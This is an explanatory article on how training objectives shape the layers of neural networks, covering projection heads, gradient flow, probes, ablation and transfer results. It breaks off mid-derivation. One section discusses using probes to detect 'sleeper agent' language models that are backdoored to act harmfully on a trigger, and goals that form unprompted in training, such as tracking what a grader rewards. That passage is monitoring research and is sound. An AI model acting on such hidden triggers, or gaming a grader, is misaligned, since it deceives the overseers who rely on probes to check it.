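# Where a training objective shows inside a neural network: encoders, heads, predictors and late layers

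## What are encoders, heads and predictors, and how can an objective's effect be located?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer transforms the output of the layer before it. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, or to raise an expected reward. That loss or reward is the training objective. Designers normally compute it from the output of the last layer, though most of the weights are in earlier layers. Practitioners have known for years that the earlier layers of a trained network transfer well to other tasks, while the last ones often fit the original task too closely. This suggests that whatever is specific to the objective collects in the last layers and leaves the rest fairly neutral. Whether that is true matters for reusing networks, and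 also for finding out what goals training has given an AI system, because anyone trying to do so has to decide which part of the network to examine.

### The parts of a network

In an image classifier, a long stack of layers called the encoder turns a photograph into a list of perhaps two thousand numbers, called the representation. A much smaller part on top, the head, turns the representation into a score for each category, and the loss compares the scores with the correct label. In symbols, h = f(x) and y = g(h), where x is the photograph, f the encoder, h the representation, g the head and y the scores. The encoder is often called the "backbone" or "trunk".

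The course text *Representation Learning* calls the boundary between encoder and head a modelling choice, since a deep network has a representation after every layer and any of them can count as the encoder's output. *Guillotine Regularization* (Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) divides a network of L layers after layer t, calling layers 1 to t the trunk and the remaining layers the head. The cut makes no difference during training, because the optimiser adjusts both sides together to minimise one loss. It matters afterwards, when a user discards the head and trains a small new one for a downstream task, meaning a later use that may differ from the original one. The user can then freeze the encoder or keep adjusting it, which is called fine-tuning.

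Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels, for instance by requiring similar outputs for two altered copies, or "views", of the same picture. The head in such a system is called a projector. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a stack of usually two or three layers between the encoder and the loss, introduced with the method SimCLR and usually discarded after training.

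A predictor maps one representation to another. In BYOL and SimSiam, two views of an image pass through two encoders, and the predictor is trained to turn the first encoder's output into the second's. The loss is the squared distance between the predictor's output and that target, after scaling both to unit length. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would reduce this loss to zero, a failure known as collapse. In other systems, the predictor's target is the representation of a hidden region of the input or of a future state. A decoder maps a representation back into the form of the input. Masked autoencoders, for example, hide patches of an image and train a decoder to fill in the missing pixels.

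Language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, have a very thin head. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) describe the standard output layer, also called the LM head or unembedding, as a single linear map followed by a softmax, which converts scores into probabilities. In the model they trained, this layer turned a hidden state of 4,096 numbers into scores for 49,152 tokens. It held about a tenth of the model's two billion weights, and the encoder held the rest.

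Replacing that layer with one that has a single output gives a network that scores text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) did this for both its reward models and its value functions. A reward model rates a finished answer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual design puts a small linear head on the last token's hidden state h, so that the reward is r = w·h + b. A value head can have the same shape, but *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines its target as the sum of rewards still to come from a given point, so it can rate a half-written answer. During reinforcement learning it serves as the "critic", whose predictions are compared with the actual results.

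### How the loss reaches the encoder

The smallest network with both parts has one weight in each. Let the encoder compute h = u·x and the head y = w·h, so that y = w·u·x, and let the loss be half the squared difference between the output and a target t:

L = ½(y − t)²

Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. The chain rule gives the two derivatives:

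- for the head: ∂L/∂w = (y − t)·u·x
- for the encoder: ∂L/∂u = w·(y − t)·x

The encoder's gradient includes the head's weight as a factor. Suppose the input is x = 2, the encoder's weight is u = 1 and the target is t = 10. If the head's weight is w = 1, the output is 2, the encoder's gradient is 1·(−8)·2 = −16, and descent raises u. If w = −1, the output is −2, the gradient is (−1)·(−12)·2 = 24, and descent lowers u. The encoder moves in opposite directions in these two cases, although only the head's weight differs. If w = 0, the encoder receives no gradient on the first step. The head does receive one, and once its weight is no longer zero, the encoder starts to move too.

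Deeper networks repeat this multiplication at each layer, so the error that reaches the first layer has been altered by every layer above it. A loss computed on the output therefore trains the encoder too, and the head determines what form that training takes.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give an example from full-sized models of how much the read-out can matter. They trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss. One kind computed the reward from the hidden state with a linear head, and the other from the probabilities that the language model assigned to the answer's tokens. The second kind relied more on superficial features of wording and did worse when the test answers were paraphrased or translated, but it did about as well or better when the subject changed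 to mathematics and code. Because the study compared whole reward models, it does not show how much of the difference lies in the encoder and how much in the read-out.

In a language model the scalar w becomes a matrix W, and the gradient at the hidden state is the transpose of W times the gradient at the token scores. An error spread over 49,152 scores has to pass into a space of 4,096 dimensions. Across several model families, Godey and Artzi found that 95 to 99 per cent of the gradient's norm is lost in this step, which they regard as a serious waste. In their experiments, a model whose output layer was cut to rank 32 needed about sixteen times as much training to reach a given loss as one with the full 4,096. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) accepts that the head compresses the gradient but disputes that this is harmful. Cutting the head's rank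 changes what the model can compute as well as the gradient that flows back. When Murugan separated the two effects in a small model, halving only the backward path raised the loss by 0.06, against 0.18 for halving the head itself. These models had about two million weights, a thousandth of the size of Godey and Artzi's, so the dispute remains open for larger models.

A less contested part of Murugan's analysis matters more for locating an objective's effect. The portion of the error that never reaches the hidden state still trains the head, although the encoder does not receive it at that step. Removing this portion from the head's update did more damage than any other intervention in the smallest model, raising the loss from 2.26 to 2.89. Training on this extra error is one way the head alone could learn something specific to the objective, though we can't infer from it how much the encoder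 changes meanwhile.

### When an objective leaves the encoder alone

Engineers can block gradients on the backward pass with a stop-gradient (sg). *FineART* (2026) defines this as an operation that returns its input unchanged on the forward pass and is treated as a constant when derivatives are computed. In the toy network, y = w·sg(u·x) gives the same output as before and training still updates w, but the gradient for u is zero.

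Many robot controllers use a pretrained vision-language model as the encoder and add a new, smaller "action expert" that outputs movements. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that gradients from the untrained expert slowed learning and made the robot worse at following spoken or written commands. The toy network suggests that this happens because a head with random weights pushes the encoder in partly random directions. *Wiring Matters* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different extra head on a robot policy. The policy averaged 85.5 per cent success when the head's gradient entered the backbone and 96.2 per cent when a stop-gradient blocked it. With the gradient let in, the policy did 7.6 points worse than one with no extra head.

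When Driess and colleagues froze the whole backbone, however, they got 0 per cent performance, because the pretrained representations lacked what control requires. They instead stopped the expert's gradient and trained the backbone to predict the same actions as discrete tokens. In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) took a driving model and independently varied whether the expert's gradient reached the backbone and whether the backbone was trained on action tokens. Letting the gradient through cut the error in predicted trajectories by roughly 25 per cent without action tokens, but made little difference with them. In simulated driving, where the model's own decisions determine what it meets next, letting the gradient through raised progress along the route by about 17 per cent with action tokens and 40 per cent without.

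A head's gradient is not inherently harmful. A stop-gradient blocks one path to the encoder, but the same target, such as a future trajectory, can still affect the encoder through a second loss. An objective leaves the encoder completely unaffected only if trainers freeze the encoder, or if they stop the gradient and no other loss trains the encoder on the same target.

Training changes any other encoder to reduce the loss. Calling such an encoder "objective-agnostic" can only mean that a different objective, with the same data and architecture, would have produced a similar one. Similarity is a matter of degree and depends on what one compares.

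### Four things that "the objective shows here" can mean

When researchers say that an objective has affected some part of a network, they may mean any of four findings, each of which requires a different method of measurement.

| Finding | Instrument |
|---|---|
| Training on the objective changed the weights of this part | Weight comparison before and after |
| Networks trained on different objectives have different representations here | Similarity measures on the same inputs |
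| This part keeps or discards certain information | Probes |
| The network's behaviour depends on this part | Ablation, patching and steering |

Comparing weights, hidden values and behaviour can give different answers even in the toy network. It multiplies its input by six both when u = 3 and w = 2 and when u = 2 and w = 3, so its behaviour is identical although both weights and the hidden value differ. A weight comparison shows where the optimiser changed the weights, but not whether the changes mattered. It works best for two checkpoints of a single run, because networks that started from different random weights may store the same features in a different order, which makes subtracting one set of weights from the other of little use.

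Similarity measures avoid that problem. A common one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), feeds the same inputs to two networks and compares the pattern of similarities among inputs in one with the pattern in the other, so rotating a representation does not change the score. However, the score does not identify what has changed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, contrast such scores with model diffing, which searches for particular features that one network has and another lacks. They warn that model diffing produces false positives, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction that carries a feature, and current methods may then report the old feature as a new one. Both methods also need a baseline, because two runs with the same objective and different random starts will differ somewhat, and only the difference beyond that can be attributed to the objective.

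### What a probe shows

A probe is a small model, often a linear map, that researchers train to predict some property from a network's internal activations while the network stays fixed. Training a probe at each layer shows where the property is easiest to predict. Bordes and colleagues did this with rendered scenes in which they controlled the object's rotation, the floor's colour and the lighting. In a network trained to predict rotation, linear probes predicted rotation best at the last layer and other properties, such as the spotlight's position, best about three to five layers earlier.

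Such a profile records what information is available at each depth, but not whether anything uses it. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and a head gives them weights 1 and 0. A probe might recover the colour of the floor perfectly from h₂, yet changing h₂ would not change the output. The loss also sends no gradient to h₂ while its weight in the head is zero, so the information there could be left over from the input. Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes of real networks can also reach high accuracy on properties that a model does not need for its task, as *Before the Choice* (2026) recounts.

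There are further ways for a probe to succeed without telling much:

- The probe may do the work itself. A flexible one can learn the property from scraps, or memorise its training set. Hewitt and Liang's control task tests for this, in the version that *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes: give every word type a random but fixed label, train the same probe on those labels, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real property.
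- The property may be a minor feature of the representation. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a linear probe can score highly although the property accounts for only a small share of the variance.
- The input may already have contained the property in readable form, in which case training need not have put it there.

The last possibility means that the words "keeps" and "discards" can overstate what a layer does. As *Before the Choice* notes, activations in a deterministic network cannot contain information that the complete input lacks, because the input determines them. But a layer can change how easily a simple probe recovers that information. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a property is absent, since a more flexible probe may still recover it.

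### What interventions show

To find out whether behaviour depends on something, one has to change it. Ablation removes or zeroes a component and measures what breaks. Amnesic probing is a finer version: it takes the direction w that a probe has found and subtracts from each activation h its component along that direction,

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

after which the probe can no longer read the property along w. If performance falls, the removed information probably mattered. A careful experiment also removes the same number of directions at random, because any removal does some damage.

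Unchanged behaviour after erasure is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues stress that it does not prove the network didn't use the information, since the network may hold a second copy or reach the same result by another pathway. Erasure can also leave traces of the target or remove neighbouring concepts.

Instead of deleting activations, activation patching copies them from a run on one input into a run on another to test whether the output changes accordingly. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen vector to the activations to test how the model's behaviour changes. Both methods can establish influence, but successful steering doesn't show how the model normally produces the behaviour. The model may respond to a direction it barely uses without steering, and the added vector can disturb several features at once.

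Probes and interventions sometimes give conflicting results. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports informative probes at a central layer in two models that handle both text and images, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening along a single direction at that layer had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B but no reliable effect in BAGEL's pathway for understanding images. Removing sixteen directions at once in that pathway had no selective effect either.

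In a reward model, the components that contribute most to the reward may not be where the preference arises. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, every layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, which later layers read. The final hidden state is the sum of these additions, so with a linear reward head, the reward splits exactly into one contribution per component. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared these contributions with the effect of patching each component in two reward models, using about 695 pairs of answers for each. The rank correlations averaged −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. Larger contributions therefore did not predict larger causal effects, plausibly because other components compensate when one changes.

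### Why the location matters for oversight

Monitoring a model with a probe requires choosing a layer and a position in the text at which to attach it. In one successful case, described by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) probed "sleeper agents", language models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then do something harmful. The probe was the difference between the average activations on two sets of contrasting statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99 per cent, so a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99 per cent of the time. Raising an alarm required only that the activations contain information distinguishing the two kinds of input.

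In that case the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to test for, and it made a large difference to the activations. When a goal forms unprompted during training, researchers have no labels for it. If its traces lie mainly in the head and the last layers, a probe in the middle layers may detect only general knowledge. The value head that served as critic during training is the most obvious place to look, but it may no longer exist, since a deployed language model needs its output layer to write text but doesn't need its value head. If the traces run through the whole network, a probe could be attached in many places, but detecting a representation of what a grader would reward wouldn't show whether the model's choices depend on it, which is what overseers need to know. A capable language model can probably form that representation simply because it has read a great deal about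 grading.

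## Why is the projection head thrown away after training?

Engineers throw the projection head away because the layer beneath it usually works better for other tasks. They found this by experiment in 2020, while competing for higher scores on image benchmarks, and the explanations came later. The finding supports the idea that a training objective most strongly affects the layers near the loss. Later experiments showed, however, that the best place to cut a network depends on the task it will be used for.

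### How SimCLR trains an encoder

The practice spread with SimCLR, a method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, developed at Google. Each training step takes a batch of N unlabelled photographs and goes as follows:

1. A program makes two altered copies of each photograph. It crops and resizes a random part, distorts the colours and blurs some of the results. The batch now holds 2N views, and the two views of one photograph form a positive pair.
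2. The encoder f, a standard image network called ResNet-50, turns each view x into a representation h = f(x) of 2,048 numbers.
3. The projector g turns h into z = g(h) = W₂σ(W₁h), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. By default z has 128 numbers.
4. The loss compares the z vectors of all the views, and its gradient trains the projector and the encoder together.

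For a positive pair (i, j), the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to unit length, and the sum runs over every view in the batch except i. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar and very similar vectors. The loss trains the network to pick out each view's partner from all the other views in the batch. With the default batch of 4,096 photographs, there are 8,190 wrong candidates for each view.

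Suppose there are only two photographs, which give four views, and τ = 0.5. If a view's similarity to its partner is 0.9 and its similarities to the other two views are 0.1 and 0, the three exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 1. The partner's share of the total is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the similarity to the partner were only 0.3, the share would fall to 0.45 and the loss would rise to 0.80. Training therefore pushes the two views of a photograph towards the same z, even when their crops and colours differ.

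So the choice of alterations is part of the objective. Chen and colleagues suspected that, with cropping alone, a network could match views by their colours, because most patches of a photograph have a similar colour distribution. Distorting the colours prevents this, but it also rewards the network for ignoring colour.

### A head that helps in training and hurts afterwards

Chen and colleagues measured the quality of a representation by freezing the network and training a linear classifier on the representation to recognise the thousand categories of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs. They first compared encoders trained with different heads. Accuracy was about 3 points higher with the nonlinear projector than with a single matrix, and more than 10 points higher than with no head. The size of z made little difference. They then compared two layers of the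 same network, and a classifier trained on h beat one trained on z by more than 10 points. The projector therefore improves the encoder during training, although its own output is a worse representation than h.

Projection heads were already in use before SimCLR. MoCo and PIRL had linear ones, and AMDIM had a nonlinear one. At least one earlier method used the projected vector as its final representation, but in SimCLR's comparison that vector performed worse than the layer before the head.

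Chen and colleagues guessed that the contrastive loss destroys information. Since training makes z insensitive to the alterations, the projector may remove things that a later task needs, such as an object's colour or orientation. To test this they added rotation, noise or an edge filter to the alterations used in training. They then trained small nonlinear probes to identify, from h or from z, what had happened to an image. The probes' accuracies, in per cent, were:

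| What the probe had to tell | Chance | From h | From z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80 | 99.3 | 97.4 |
| Rotation by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 25 | 67.6 | 25.6 |
| Original or with added noise | 50 | 99.5 | 59.6 |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50 | 96.6 | 56.3 |

In this test h and z both had 2,048 numbers, so a narrower output can't explain the difference. A probe could barely read rotation from z, the projector's output, but it could still tell almost perfectly whether a view was in colour or grey. The training procedure turned about a fifth of the views grey, so the loss rewarded ignoring colour too. The projector therefore doesn't remove everything that the loss rewards removing.

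The table also compares two layers of a single network. It has no matching encoder trained on unrotated views, so it doesn't show how much information about rotation the encoder itself lost. With an accuracy of 67.6 per cent, that loss could be considerable.

### Replications, and a first exception

In March 2020, Chen, Fan and colleagues added SimCLR's nonlinear head to MoCo, a rival method from Facebook, in *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning*. The head's benefit depended on the task used to measure it. ImageNet accuracy rose from 60.6 to 62.9 per cent, and to 66.2 once they had retuned the temperature. On object detection, for which they fine-tuned the network, average precision rose only from 55.9 to 56.4. Adding blur to the image alterations, without the new head, helped ImageNet accuracy less than the retuned head did (63.4) but helped detection slightly more (56.8).

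The Google group found the first exception to discarding the whole head. In June 2020, in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues trained SimCLR with a deeper projector and tried fine-tuning from different layers inside it. When they had labels for only 1 or 10 per cent of ImageNet, keeping the projector's first layer usually worked best. With all the labels, they fine-tuned from h. Together, the deeper projector and the later starting point improved accuracy with 1 per cent of the labels by up to 14 per cent in relative terms. They pointed out that keeping one layer of the head is the same as using an encoder with one more layer and a head with one fewer.

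By the end of the year researchers were also asking whether the projector has to learn anything. Appalaraju, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Good Practices in Self-supervised Representation Learning*, trained the improved MoCo with several heads and compared the ImageNet accuracy of the resulting encoders:

| Head during training | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Trained projector | 64.4 |
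| Trained projector, more layers | 63.9 |
| Random projector, frozen throughout | 62.9 |
| Trained projector, narrower | 62.2 |
| None | 59.2 |

The encoder lost 5.2 points without a projector, and a projector that was never trained recovered 3.7 of them. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from putting a nonlinear transformation between the encoder and the loss, and doesn't require the head to learn the objective's peculiarities.

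Appalaraju and colleagues also reconstructed images from the representations. Reconstructions from h kept most of an object's colour, shape, position and orientation, while those from z kept only what best distinguished the image from others. Reconstructions from an encoder trained without a head were as poor as those from z. This comparison covers only a few pictures, so it is weaker evidence than the accuracies, but it agrees with them. Without a head, the encoder still loses information, because the loss is applied directly to its own last layers.

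### The same effect with labels

Appalaraju and colleagues remarked that a projection head often did little for supervised training, which uses labelled images. That impression came largely from testing networks on the categories they had trained on. In *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) instead trained networks on 652 ImageNet categories, most of them living things, and tested them on 348 categories of tools, vehicles and other artefacts. They fitted a separate classifier to the output of each of a ResNet-50's five stages.

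In the ordinary supervised network, trained on living things, accuracy on artefacts fell between the fourth stage and the fifth. It also fell in the original MoCo, which has no nonlinear projector, but kept rising in BYOL and the improved MoCo, which have one. Removing BYOL's projector lowered accuracy by 23.3 points. When Wang and colleagues put a projector between the supervised encoder and its classifier, and discarded it after training, the drop at the fifth stage disappeared and accuracy on artefacts rose from 55.9 to 63.1 per cent. Tripling the length of training lowered the plain network's accuracy to 54.4 per cent and raised that of the network with the projector to 64.1.

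Discarding the projector can be a problem after supervised training, because people often want a network that recognises its training categories. Self-supervised training largely avoids this problem, since nobody needs the finished network to match cropped photographs. Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2022), in *No Reason for No Supervision*, trained supervised networks with many projector designs, discarded the projectors, and tested the encoders on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. By varying the design, they could trade accuracy on the training task for accuracy on other tasks. They recommended two models, one for ImageNet and one for transfer. They trained each configuration only once, so small differences between designs may be noise.

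### Guillotine Regularization

Bordes and colleagues brought these results under one description. With θ for the weights of the trunk, below the cut, and φ for those of the head above it, training and reuse are two separate minimisations:

- training: choose θ and φ to minimise L_source(head_φ(trunk_θ(x)))
- reuse: keep θ, and choose w to minimise L_target(s_w(trunk_θ(x)))

L_source is the loss of the original task, L_target is the loss of the downstream task, and s_w is a small new head, usually linear. The second line keeps the trunk's weights θ, which the original loss helped shape, but drops the old head's weights φ. The "guillotine" in the name refers to this removal. Bordes and colleagues introduced the new name partly because adding a projector is an architectural decision, while removing layers is a choice that users can make separately for each task.

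For their main measurement, they trained a ResNet-50 with a three-layer head, using several self-supervised methods and ordinary supervision, three times each. They then fitted linear probes to the trunk and to every layer of the head. On ImageNet, the probe on the trunk of a self-supervised network was up to 30 percentage points more accurate than the probe on the last layer of the head. In the supervised networks, the probe on the last layer of the head was the most accurate, and the probe on the trunk was significantly less accurate.

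The last layer is good at recognising ImageNet categories when the network is trained to do so. Both kinds of network had the same layers and learned from the same photographs, so being last cannot by itself make a layer bad at this task. The architecture alone doesn't create the gap between layers either, because in Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method, the layers performed about equally well at the start of training and their performance diverged after about ten passes through the data.

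Bordes and colleagues also varied settings such as the temperature and the learning rate. Accuracy at the trunk stayed nearly constant, while accuracy at the last projector layer changed a lot. This fits the idea that the head absorbs much of what is specific to a particular version of the objective. The evidence is indirect, though, because two trunks can classify equally well and still represent images differently.

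### The best layer moves

The claim that Bordes and colleagues stress most is a qualification of the practice they named. The best layer to read from changed with the downstream task, with the data and with the way they had optimised the network. Several of their comparisons show the dependence on the task:

| Training task | Later task | Where a linear probe did best |
|---|---|---|
| Classify ImageNet | Classify ImageNet | Last projector layer |
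| Classify ImageNet | Scenes (Places205) or rendered shapes (CLEVR) | Second projector layer |
| SimCLR | ImageNet, all labels | Trunk |
| SimCLR | ImageNet, 1 per cent of the labels | First projector layer |
| SimCLR | Satellite images (EuroSAT) or CLEVR | First projector layer |

For SimCLR, the best layer for ImageNet moved from the trunk to the projector when only the number of labels changed, which matches what the Google group had found with fine-tuning. The best layer therefore depends on more than how far apart two tasks are. A more compact late representation may be easier to learn from when examples are scarce. In a different test, Bordes and colleagues kept the supervised network's ImageNet task but corrupted the test images. The error was 63.3 at the trunk, 58.0 at the first projector layer and 59.0 at the last, so the best cut kept the first projector layer and removed the later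 ones.

Bordes and colleagues found the same dependence within a single set of images, their rendered scenes. In the network trained to predict rotation, the last layer was the best place to read rotation but not lighting. When they trained SimCLR on the same scenes, the properties were easiest to read before the projector, but the best layer to cut at still depended on the property. Rotation was easiest to read at the encoder's fourth block and the spotlight's hue at its third.

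The training recipe also affected how much the layers differed. Bordes and colleagues trained the supervised network in two ways. With the AdamW optimiser, a small learning rate and no further regularisation, the network overfitted, which means that it fitted its training images much better than new ones, and probes on its different layers had very similar accuracies. With stochastic gradient descent and the usual weight decay, momentum and learning-rate schedule, the network generalised much better and its layers differed significantly. The recipes differ in too many ways to credit the optimiser alone. Even so, when researchers compare layers to find an objective's effects, similar accuracies may only mean that the network has overfitted.

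In a further experiment they trained the network on 250 randomly chosen ImageNet categories and then fitted probes for other groups of 250 categories that it had never trained on. The projector gave the best accuracy for new photographs of the training categories. For the held-out categories the best layer was earlier. It was the trunk according to the paper's main text, but the first projector layer according to the figure caption. Either way, changing only the categories moved the best layer away from the output.

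All these comparisons change the later task or the training recipe. The most convincing experiment keeps SimCLR's loss formula and directly changes how well training matches later use. Standard SimCLR treats two altered copies of one photograph as a positive pair. Bordes and colleagues trained a second version that paired near neighbours, images that a previously trained network represented similarly, and a third that paired photographs from the same ImageNet category. With neighbours as pairs, the trunk's advantage over the projector shrank considerably on several datasets. With same-category pairs, the last projector layer did much better than the trunk on ImageNet. In images generated from the representations, a golden retriever's breed was lost in the last projector layers under the standard pairs but was preserved in every layer under same-category pairs.

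According to *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), the main self-supervised frameworks all still use a small projector and discard it after pretraining. There are now several theories of why this works, including the information bottleneck of *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) and the "geometric buffer" that Chaudhry (2026) proposes in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) examines what projectors encode.

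### Specialised relative to what?

Late layers are specialised relative to a second task, which people often leave out when they summarise these findings. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) defines features learned on task A as general to the extent that they are useful for another task B, so their generality depends on how similar A and B are. Yosinski and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on halves of ImageNet, copied the first n layers of one network into another, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half of the categories. The copied layers transferred worse when one half contained man-made things and the other natural ones than when the categories were split at random.

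As a control, Yosinski and colleagues also copied layers from a network and retrained the rest on the same task, where specialisation could do no harm. Accuracy still fell when they cut the network in the middle, especially after layers 4 and 5, because neighbouring layers had adapted to one another and the new upper layers couldn't relearn that adaptation. When they transferred layers to a different task, this effect accounted for most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, and specialisation accounted for most of it at layers 6 and 7. A drop in accuracy after cutting a network therefore doesn't always mean that the layers below the cut are specific to the old task.

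The specialised layers are the best ones to use when the later task is the training task itself. Likewise, a property that the loss requires the network to output should be easiest to read near the end, as rotation was in the network trained to predict it, while one that the loss ignores or suppresses should be easier to read in earlier layers.

The earlier layers can be useful for many tasks and still depend heavily on the training objective. In Wang and colleagues' results for BYOL, for example, the same encoder layer reached 62.3 per cent on new categories when training had included a projector and 39.0 per cent when it had not. Experiments with cut networks show that some information becomes harder to read close to the loss, but they do not measure how different the encoder would have been under another objective.

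The part of a network that specialises in the training objective can also include the late layers of the encoder, not just the head. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a vision model with 1.9 billion weights to match images with their captions, then tested its layers on many other tasks. Its middle layers rivalled models built specially for answering questions about images or for spatial tasks such as detecting objects and estimating depth. In almost all cases performance then fell rapidly towards the end of the encoder, though it fell less on tasks closer to the original training. Of two comparison models, DINOv2, which had learned from images alone with a spatial objective, declined in its late layers on questions about images, while AIMv2, which had learned to produce captions, declined on tracking and detection.

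Bolya and colleagues concluded that the last six layers in a smaller version of their model were working as a "decoder" for the matching task. Removing a designated projection head would have left those six layers in place. Further training on language or spatial tasks then brought the useful features to the end of the network, so the late layers came to serve a new objective.

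## What does the head absorb, and why does the encoder keep more?

The projector in SimCLR and the last layers of Bolya and colleagues' model both lie between the representation that people reuse and the loss. There are several possible explanations for why the layers below keep more information. Gradient descent may weight features more unequally with each layer. The head may filter out what the loss doesn't need, or undergo most of the shrinkage that contrastive losses cause. It may also change what the loss requires of the encoder. These explanations overlap, and most of the experiments support more than one.

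### Unequal weights build up with depth

*Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (Xue, Gan and colleagues, 2024) starts with a network of two linear layers, an encoder matrix W₁ and a head matrix W₂, so the output is z = W₂W₁x.

The toy network y = w·u·x shows the main idea. Suppose that training changes the weights continuously. Then u² changes at the rate −2uw(y − t)x, where t is the target, because its rate of change is 2u times that of u. Since w² changes at the same rate, the difference between u² and w² stays constant. If the two weights start equal in size, they stay equal in size, and the size of each is the square root of the size of their product.

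For matrices, the corresponding condition is W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂, and layers that satisfy it are called "balanced". Gradient descent in infinitesimal steps preserves this condition in the same way. A singular value is the factor by which a matrix stretches one particular direction. Balanced layers have the same singular values, and the output directions of W₁ line up with the directions that W₂ stretches, so each singular value of the whole network is the square of the corresponding one in each layer.

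Suppose the whole network multiplies one feature by 9 and another by 1. The encoder then multiplies them by √9 = 3 and √1 = 1, and the head does the same. The ratio between the features is 3 to 1 before the head and 9 to 1 after it. With three balanced layers, the ratio would be about 2.1 after the first, 4.3 after the second and 9 after the third.

In Xue and colleagues' model of contrastive training, the weight of a feature after the head is

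(1 − α)φ / (φ² + σ²)

where φ is the feature's strength in the data, σ² is the variance of the added noise, and α is the probability that the image alterations randomise the feature. If two features are equally strong, and the alterations randomise one of them in a tenth of the views and the other in nine tenths, their weights have the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. The formula also gives small weights to features that are very weak or very strong.

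Both layers keep both features in this example, but a classifier that depends on the weaker feature needs more labelled examples to find it. The number needed grows with the squared length of the representation divided by the squared weight of the relevant feature. If both features have unit strength in the new task, this ratio is (3² + 1²)/1² = 10 before the head and (9² + 1²)/1² = 82 after it. For a task that depends on the stronger feature, the ratios are 10/9 and 82/81, so the head's output is slightly better. This matches the finding that late layers are best for the training task.

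The derivation assumes linear layers of suitable width, infinitesimal steps and a balanced start. Xue and colleagues reach the same weights without the last two assumptions if training ends at the smallest weights that minimise the loss. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly. But the balance condition holds for any loss and any number of linear layers, so the argument also covers training with labels and doesn't require a layer designated as the head.

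With nonlinear layers, the encoder can keep a feature that is absent after the head. Xue and colleagues prove this for a simple network with thresholds, in which the alterations always destroy one of the features. Training drives that feature's weight to zero after the head, but for certain starting weights it stays above zero in the encoder. Once the head's output no longer depends on the feature, the encoder's weight for it gets no gradient, so the loss stops pushing that weight down. The encoder therefore keeps the feature partly because of its random starting weights. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, would eventually remove it. In an experiment with handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, strong weight decay reduced the encoder's advantage over the head and could even reverse it.

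Xue and colleagues also trained networks on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and tested them on its 100 fine categories. With ordinary supervised training, accuracy on the broad categories was about the same before and after the head (53.1 and 53.2 per cent), but accuracy on the fine categories fell from 33.7 per cent before the head to 29.7 per cent after it.

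Their most direct test replaced the trained head with a fixed one that only reweights. It leaves the first number of the representation alone, divides the second by a constant κ, the third by κ², and so on. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Task after training | No head | Trained head | Fixed reweighting head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, after training on photographs with digits | 77.0 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
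| Fine categories, contrastive training with labels | 21.8 | 36.0 | 30.2 |
| Fine categories, ordinary supervised training | 31.4 | 33.7 | 32.2 |
| Cars in a changed mix of images, few examples | 82.2 | 86.1 | 87.0 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that reweighting accounts for all or most of the head's benefit. That is true of the digits and the cars, but for the fine categories the fixed head recovered about 60 per cent of the benefit in one case and a third in the other, so something besides reweighting may also contribute.

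### The head as a filter

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, describe training as a chain, Y → X → Z₁ → Z₂ → R. Y is the property that a later task needs, X the image, Z₁ the encoder's output, Z₂ the head's output and R the training target. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. They prove that

I(Y; Z₁) ≥ I(Z₁; R) − I(Z₁; Z₂) + I(R; Y)

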